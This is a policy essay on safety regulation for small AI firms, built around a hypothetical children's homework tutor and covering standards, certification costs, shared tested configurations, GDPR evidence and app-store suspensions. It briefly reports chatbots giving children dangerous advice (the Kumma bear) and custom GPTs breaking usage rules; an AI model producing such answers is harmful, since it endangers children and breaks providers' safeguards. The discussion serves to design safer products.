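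But the firm could do all of this and still sell a tutor that gives children dangerous advice. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act concerns products. The Commission rejected the standard as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and rights.

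BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) adds that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks the strategy for legal compliance that the Act requires. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if firms need a second standard, but the Commission's objection supports its claim. EN 18286 fits the Act better, but it is still a standard for procedures, so it is unlikely to specify how many long conversations the teacher should hold with a simulated twelve-year-old.

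### What happened when a voluntary code became law

Makers of internet-connected devices went through a similar process a few years earlier. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for products such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI, another European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Britain made three of the guidelines compulsory in April 2024. Makers may not use the same default password on every device, must tell people how to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

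The second requirement is easy to check from outside, because a maker either publishes a reporting policy or doesn't. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a survey of this since 2018. The latest edition, by Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, covers 491 makers of popular devices around the world:

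| Year | Makers with a reporting policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Britain publishes its voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI publishes a specification |
| 2020 | 18.9% | EN 303 645 becomes a European standard |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Britain passes its law in December |
| 2023 | 24.0% | The survey adds many more makers |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The British law takes effect in April |
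| 2025 | 40.5% | |

During the voluntary years from 2018 to 2022, the share rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year. It rose by 11.6 points in the year the law took effect and by 4.9 points the year after, close to the old pace. The law therefore seems to have caused a jump without speeding up growth afterward.

A second measure supports this. The British law also requires makers to say when they will respond to a report. The share that did so more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some makers' new policies name the British law.

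But the figures can't isolate the British law's effect, because the sample changes each year and the EU was preparing its own rules. In the United States, which had no equivalent law, the share of popular brands with a policy rose from 45% to 78% in a year at three big retailers, compared with a rise from 73% to 86% at six British retailers. Some of the American rise could still come from the British law, since a company that writes a policy for Britain will usually put it on its worldwide website. The researchers also capped the sample at 15 brands per shop in 2025, which probably removed more obscure names from the American sample.

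Of the 68 makers that joined the survey in 2025, only 16 (24%) had a policy, compared with 43% of the 423 that stayed from the year before. A basic policy takes an afternoon to write, and free templates exist, so the effort can't be the main obstacle. Many newcomers may never have heard of the requirement, or may not expect anyone to enforce it. One GPS tracker on Walmart's website had no brand name, so a security researcher who found a flaw in it would have nobody to tell.

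Even makers that publish a policy may not maintain it. Tefal's product manuals linked to a policy that no longer loaded, and a file with Life360's contact details had expired almost three years earlier. A small AI firm could likewise publish an address for reporting bad answers and never read the messages.

### One approved radio in many products

A toymaker usually buys the Wi-Fi radio for a talking bear as a finished module. The FCC, the American communications regulator, requires approval for radio transmitters because they can interfere with one another. Modular approval lets the toymaker use the approval that the module's maker already holds. According to an early FCC notice, this was meant to spare manufacturers a new authorisation each time they put the same transmitter in a new device. The agency wrote the practice into its regulations in 2007 (Federal Register, 2007).

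Under eCFR's *§ 15.212 Modular transmitters*, the current text of the rule, the process works roughly like this:

1. The module's maker designs it to work safely whatever surrounds it. The module needs its own shielding and power regulation, and it must keep within the limits even if the host product sends it too much data. The antenna must be permanently attached or use a special connector.
2. The maker has the module tested alone, outside any other device.
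3. The maker writes instructions that explain the conditions for using the module.
4. The toymaker installs the module according to the instructions and labels the bear to show that it contains an approved transmitter.
5. The toymaker tests the rest. The bear's other electronics can also emit radio noise, so the finished product needs its own test with the module installed, according to ManualsLib's *Module Integration Guide*.

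The approval is valid only under the conditions in which it was granted. Many modules are approved only for use at least 20 cm from people. Host makers must confirm that their product keeps that distance, according to a guide on the chipmaker Infineon's forum. A bear that a child hugs doesn't, so the toymaker needs either more tests or a module approved for closer use. The toymaker can also lose the benefit of the approval by altering the module, fitting a more powerful or different type of antenna, or combining it with another transmitter in a way the approval doesn't cover.

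Modules that passed their tests separately need particular care when combined. Similar guidance reproduced on manuals.online warns host makers not to assume that a certified module relieves them of responsibility for the finished product.

The rule also covers radios that come in two parts, with the controlling software on a separate piece of hardware. The laboratory must test these inside a typical host. The radio must not transmit unless the two parts confirm electronically that they are approved to work together. These radios are more like a chatbot than ordinary modules are, because software outside the radio can change what it does.

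### A shorter form for online shops

Online shops can reuse another company's security work in a similar way. The large card companies founded a council that writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and banks impose it on shops by contract. A shop that stores or processes card numbers may have to answer more than 200 questions about its security. If customers enter their card numbers only on a page run by a certified payment processor, the shop can usually answer about 30 instead.

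A shop that uses the shorter form still has to protect its passwords, install security updates and check that its processor is certified. A thief who breaks into the shop's website could replace the link to the processor with a fake payment page, and the customer would never reach the processor. In 2025 the council dropped some detailed requirements on this point for these shops, but it made them confirm that their sites were not vulnerable to such attacks.

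Most small shops complete the questionnaire themselves, so a careless owner can tick the wrong boxes. But moving card numbers off the shop's computers still makes customers safer, because a thief who copies the shop's database won't find card numbers in it.

### What this could look like for the homework tutor

A model provider could offer a configuration for schoolchildren that it, or an independent laboratory, has tested as a whole. The firm would be free to change the parts that make the tutor its own and unable to change those that keep it safe:

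| Part of the tutor | Who controls it | If the firm wants something else |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, safety instructions and filters | Provider, locked | The approval no longer applies |
| Age range and longest conversation | Firm, within tested limits | Going beyond the limits requires a new full test |
| Subject, teaching style and example exercises | Firm | The firm repeats a short acceptance test |
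| Fine-tuning, web search and photo uploads | Switched off | Adding one requires a new full test |
| Name, price and colours | Firm | No test |

Suppose the full test consists of 30,000 conversations between the tutor and software that plays a difficult twelve-year-old. If none produces a dangerous answer, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000 conversations. In a conversation of 100 exchanges at 200 tokens each, the tutor uses about a million tokens, because the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. The software playing the pupil uses about a million more. At a dollar per million tokens, each conversation costs about $2 and the full test costs $60,000, not counting the people who design it and check the results. That is far too much for the tutor firm alone, but if 400 firms share the configuration and split the cost, each pays only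 $150.

The firm's own acceptance test could be much smaller. After adding the teacher's instructions and exercises, the firm might run 300 of the same conversations for $600. If none goes wrong, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The firm would learn whether its changes had done serious damage, and it would rely on the provider's test for rarer faults.

Under that division, the short test can miss a large rise in dangerous answers. If the teacher's instructions raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the test would miss the change about three times in four. But if all 400 firms sent in their results, the provider could search 120,000 conversations for the kinds of instruction that cause trouble. It could then forbid them or test them properly.

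### Does safety carry over from the model to the product?

Critics of this approach can argue that a harmless change to a safe model does not always produce a safe product. System prompts, connected tools, fine-tuning and model updates can all change how a model behaves. Kumma, the talking bear, was unsafe even though it ran on a model that millions of adults used every day.

Rodriguez and colleagues' tests of custom GPTs give a rough idea of how often a model's good behaviour carries over to products built on it. Where plain GPT-4 followed OpenAI's rules, about one custom GPT in ten still broke them. Many of the builders wanted their chatbots to break the rules, and none of them had locked settings, so a well-meaning firm should do better. It still needs to test its own product, because tests of the model alone would have missed these failures.

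Radio engineers also know that safe parts can make an unsafe product. Their rules work because they understand the main ways a host product can affect a radio module, such as a different antenna or a second transmitter, and can write a condition for each. They can also shield the module from the rest of the product. But nobody has a complete list of what changes a chatbot's behaviour. The provider's safety instructions, the firm's system prompt and the child's question all reach the model as text, so a badly worded instruction from the teacher can weaken the provider's instructions, and no shield can prevent this.

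A filter that checks each reply separately comes closest to shielding. If the filter never sees the firm's system prompt, the prompt can't make it more lenient. A limit on conversation length also works regardless of the prompt. These controls won't catch a wrong explanation of fractions, but they could catch sexual content or instructions for lighting a match. A safety claim about a tested configuration is therefore more credible if it covers a short list of serious dangers than if it covers everything a parent might mean by "safe".

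Fine-tuning is the clearest case for withdrawing the approval, since even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. Connected tools are nearly as difficult, because a tutor with web search can bring in untested text, and one that can send email can do harm even if its replies to the child are perfect.

Model updates are easier to manage if the provider keeps the tested version available for a fixed period, such as one school year. FCC rules let makers make minor changes to certified equipment without asking, but require new test results for changes that worsen its radio performance. Similarly, a provider could correct a spelling mistake in its safety instructions without retesting, but repeat the full test before replacing the model. Each firm would then repeat its $600 test before moving its pupils to the new version.

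### The tools that already exist

A small firm can already get many safety tools from other companies, often free. OpenAI's moderation service checks text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight models that sort text according to a policy the developer writes. A toymaker could use one to block answers that tell a young child where to find knives, which an ordinary filter would let through. Meta offers its Llama Guard filters for download. Google lets developers adjust the Gemini API's filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but its protections against the worst material, including content that endangers children, are always on, much like the locked settings in the tutor example.

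Singapore has gone furthest in helping firms test finished products. Its Project Moonshot, released in 2024, is free software for running test questions and simulated attacks against AI applications. In May 2025 the government published a draft starter kit that recommends tests for four common problems: invented facts, undesirable content, leaks of confidential information and vulnerability to malicious prompts. A firm using these tools tests the whole application, including its system prompt and filters, as the tutor firm needs to do.

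In a related 2025 pilot, Singapore paired specialist testing companies with 17 organisations that used generative AI. The organisers concluded that testers had to choose tests to fit each application's use and that suitable test data seldom existed in advance. This is a problem for a three-person firm, because choosing tests is the part of the work it knows least about. If the firm builds a tutor for children, a shared set of test conversations would save it more work than another general testing tool.

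None of these tools gives the firm an approval that others have to accept. A radio module's test is useful to a toymaker because the FCC recognises it, and a shop can use the shorter questionnaire because the banks have agreed to accept it. The tutor firm could use OpenAI's filter, pass all of Singapore's tests, and still have to answer the same questions from Apple, an insurer and each school.

A provider may also hesitate to call a configuration safe for children, because it could be liable under the component-parts doctrine if it designs and locks half of the tutor. But the provider would win customers who now have to assemble their own safeguards, and it would know in advance that its model was talking to children. A legislature could encourage providers to offer such a configuration by protecting them from liability for changes a firm makes outside the tested limits, while leaving them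 responsible for faults in the configuration itself.

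## What do safety rules cost small firms?

Even if its model provider supplied a tested configuration, the firm that makes the homework tutor would still have to run tests and answer questions. Much of this work takes about as long for a product with 500 users as for one with five million.

Suppose a new rule costs every firm €10,000 a year. The tutor firm, with revenue of €200,000, would spend 5% of that revenue on compliance, while a rival with revenue of €20 million would spend 0.05%. The gap narrows if the rival sells many products, because each product needs its own documents and tests.

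### What the AI Act was supposed to cost

The European Commission published cost estimates in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The estimates are based on the hours each task would take an average firm, multiplied by average pay in the technology sector.

| Task | Estimated cost per high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Meeting the data requirements | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
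| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness, if the firm doesn't already work on them | €10,733 |
| Human oversight, which the system's user pays for | €7,764 a year |
| Outside review of the documents, if the system needs one | €3,000–7,500 |

The first three items add up to nearly €11,000. The Commission assumed that firms would do about a third of this work anyway, which left €6,000–7,000 in extra costs for a system that cost €170,000 to develop. It also estimated that firms with fewer than ten employees add an average of €69,000 a year in value, roughly their sales minus what they pay suppliers. For large companies the average is €71.6 million. A cost of €6,500 is over 9% of the average for the small firms and less than 0.01% of the average for large companies.

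The tutor firm would face these costs only if it sold a high-risk product, such as a version that marks exams. But it could probably build that version on a rented model for far less than €170,000. If development cost €20,000, compliance would add about a third to that cost.

The estimate also leaves out the cost of the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk products. Commission staff said most companies making AI already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included this cost and warned that the rules could cost a small business up to €400,000 for one product.

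CEPS, a research institute that had worked on the official estimates, objected to that figure in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). CEPS put the cost of a new system at €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, and stressed that only firms without an existing system would pay the full amount. A three-person firm almost certainly has none, so even the low estimate would take nearly all of the tutor firm's annual revenue.

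The simpler version that the 2026 Omnibus allows small firms should cost much less. The European Commission expected its original proposal to save €297–433 million in total, but the maths teacher can't work out from that figure what her own firm will pay.

Current prices for ISO/IEC 42001 certification roughly show what outside auditors charge. Elevate Consult puts the first certification audit at $7,000–20,000 for organisations with up to 50 people, although one accredited certifier quotes $20,000–40,000. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost* gives $15,000–60,000 for small and mid-sized organisations, including preparation and consultants. In Britain, ISMS.online gives £8,000 to more than £50,000, depending on the organisation's size. These companies sell compliance services, so their figures are more like price lists than independent research.

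The cheapest audit costs $7,000. For the same money, the tutor firm could run 3,500 long test conversations at the $2 each estimated earlier. If none produced a dangerous answer, the firm could be about 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers was below 1 in 1,100. A school would learn more about the tutor from these tests than from the audit, though less about the firm's procedures.

### What happened to apps after Europe's privacy law

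Nobody appears to have measured how many small AI firms a safety law drives out of business. The closest evidence concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them within a year. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared around the time GDPR took effect. The apps that left accounted for only 3.3% of usage on average.

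The fall in new apps matters more. Launches dropped by 47.2%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so many of the apps that were never launched would probably have been popular. This suggests that developers couldn't reliably predict which apps would succeed, because otherwise higher costs would mostly have stopped the failures.

To estimate the loss, the researchers modelled how people choose between apps and then removed 47.2% of the apps at random. Consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, fell by 32%. This estimate is for the long run, when every available app was released after the law. The loss is 17.5% if developers can partly predict which apps will succeed, and about 13% if people can replace a missing app much more easily than in the main estimate.

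Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already left the business.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, attribute most of the disappearances to Google. In 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps, and it was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in March, well before the GDPR took effect, which looks more like a removal by Google than thousands of developers making the same decision. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop. They also say that many of the lost apps may have been copies of popular ones with advertising trackers added.

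This objection is strong against the figure for lost apps but weaker against the figure for new apps, which the welfare estimate depends on, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. But the study has no real control group. Apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, disappeared about as often as apps from EU developers. Either the law affected developers everywhere or many of the apps disappeared for another reason.

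The evidence on privacy is mixed. Janßen and colleagues found that the share of new apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun before the law. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), another study involving Kollnig, compared about a million Google Play apps from 2017 with a million from 2020. The typical app contained links to 9 tracking addresses in 2017 and 11 in 2020, and the share with at least one rose from 88% to 91%. An address in an app's code doesn't prove that the app sent data there, but these figures give little sign that tracking went away. Violations continue, and *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) found that games were the main source among the Android apps it examined.

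The number of products lost to an AI safety rule can't show whether the rule is too burdensome, because it is meant to stop some products, such as a talking toy bunny that tells three-year-olds where to find bleach. The rule does harm when its paperwork deters a careful developer, such as a maths teacher, while a careless competitor ignores it.

### Who should get an easier ride?

Lawmakers can exempt small firms, simplify their paperwork, or base their duties on a product's risk and number of users. An exemption saves small firms the most money, but a firm's headcount is a poor measure of how much harm its product can do.

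In March 2025 TechCrunch profiled Cal AI, an app that uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate the calories in a photographed meal. Two of its founders were 18 and still at school, and one of them said the app had passed five million downloads in eight months. A calorie counter can be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder. A law that exempted very small firms could exempt an app like this but cover a company with 300 employees that forecasts demand for garden furniture, where the risk of harm is lower.

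The tutor firm could grow in the same way. Suppose the tutor gives a dangerous answer in one in 10,000 conversations, and each pupil has twenty conversations a month. With 500 pupils, it would give about one dangerous answer a month. With 500,000 pupils, it would give about 1,000, and the firm might still have three employees. In 2021, the Commission rejected an exemption for small firms, partly because they can reach millions of people through digital products.

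Simpler paperwork gives firms less to write and keeps the protection, but it doesn't make the tests cheaper. A short form could ask for the users' ages, the model version, the test results and the name of someone to call. It might also help firms understand the law, since 36% of the German developers said they lacked knowledge of the GDPR's details.

Duties based on risk spare most small firms altogether. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk. Basing some duties on the number of users would also delay the larger costs until a product had grown. For example, a regulator could require every children's chatbot to pass a basic test for serious dangers before its first sale, a longer test at 10,000 users and an outside audit at a million. The first test is essential because even a chatbot with few users can hurt a child. The maker of a free app that reaches a million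 people without earning much could still struggle to pay for the audit.

### Staying below the limit

Thresholds can also discourage growth. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far more firms just below that threshold than just above it. Some firms may be misreporting their size rather than staying small.

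There seems to be no similar study of AI firms. AI firms can easily stay below a headcount limit by using contractors and coding agents, so such a limit might do little to slow their growth and still fail to cover their largest products. A limit on users is harder to avoid because turning customers away costs money, though a founder could still divide users between several companies. The EU's definition of a small firm generally counts the staff of linked companies together, and a rule based on users would need to count their users together too.

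ACT, a trade group for app developers, argues in its *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) that a sudden jump to full duties can discourage firms from growing in Europe. It wants some of the relief for small firms extended to somewhat larger companies, though growing firms would then face the same jump at a larger size. SMEunited, which represents small businesses in Europe, welcomed the delay to parts of the AI Act. Its president said that firms "must be able to rely on clear rules and adapted tools" before they start work on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). That request is reasonable because firms still lack most of the promised standards.

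Consumer advocates worry about what happens to users in the meantime. Most non-governmental organisations that answered the European Commission's 2025 consultation on simplifying digital rules opposed weaker protection, especially on privacy and AI, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). Many small-business associations also wanted to keep rules that help small firms compete on equal terms. Consumer organisations sent only 1.6% of the 512 responses, while companies and business associations sent 63%, so the number of responses on each side is a poor measure of what the public wants.

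### When a private company makes the rules

Model providers and app stores also impose costs, usually without publishing an estimate first. These costs are normally lower than legal ones, since opening an account takes minutes and needs no auditor, but a suspension can cost much more. A three-week suspension would cost the tutor firm about €11,500 of its €200,000 annual revenue, even if every pupil came back. That is more than the Commission's basic estimate for a high-risk system, and nearly twice the firm's maximum fine for most breaches of the AI Act. Long delays in App Store review can also cost a new firm weeks of sales.

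Kollnig and Binns suggest that Google's own clean-up removed more small developers' apps than the GDPR did, but they could not separate the two effects without data from Google. They want app stores to publish statistics on how they police apps.

Private rules can also fail to change how firms make money. In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Kesler, one of the Google Play researchers, followed 580,000 apps for four years afterwards. PPC Land reports that the expected move from advertising to paid apps did not happen and that data collection increased.

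A firm removed from an app store has some rights in the EU. Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, the store must explain its decision, offer an internal complaints procedure and usually give 30 days' notice before ending its service to the firm. The Digital Services Act also requires an explanation and a complaints procedure, and it lets the firm take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding.

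The Commission considers most of the 2019 regulation redundant and has proposed repealing it. The rules on termination and complaints would stay until the end of 2032. In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands object that small firms would lose advance notice of changed terms and, eventually, of termination. They add that the newer complaints procedure doesn't cover some disputes, such as those over technical faults, and that national regulators would lose power to step in. The proposal was still under negotiation in October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated tracker.

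ACT supports the repeal, although the regulation protects the small developers ACT represents. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that ACT got more than half of its funding from Apple, which would have fewer obligations without the regulation.

The tutor firm has weaker protection if its model provider closes its account. The EU's complaint rights mainly cover services that host other people's content or connect businesses with consumers, and selling access to a model through an API probably isn't either. The firm would have to rely on its contract and the provider's own appeals process. In the United States, it would usually be in much the same position in a dispute with an app store.

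A legislature could require model providers to answer appeals within, say, three working days. Unless a child was in immediate danger, the provider could keep the tutor running with stricter filters and shorter conversations until someone had read the appeal.
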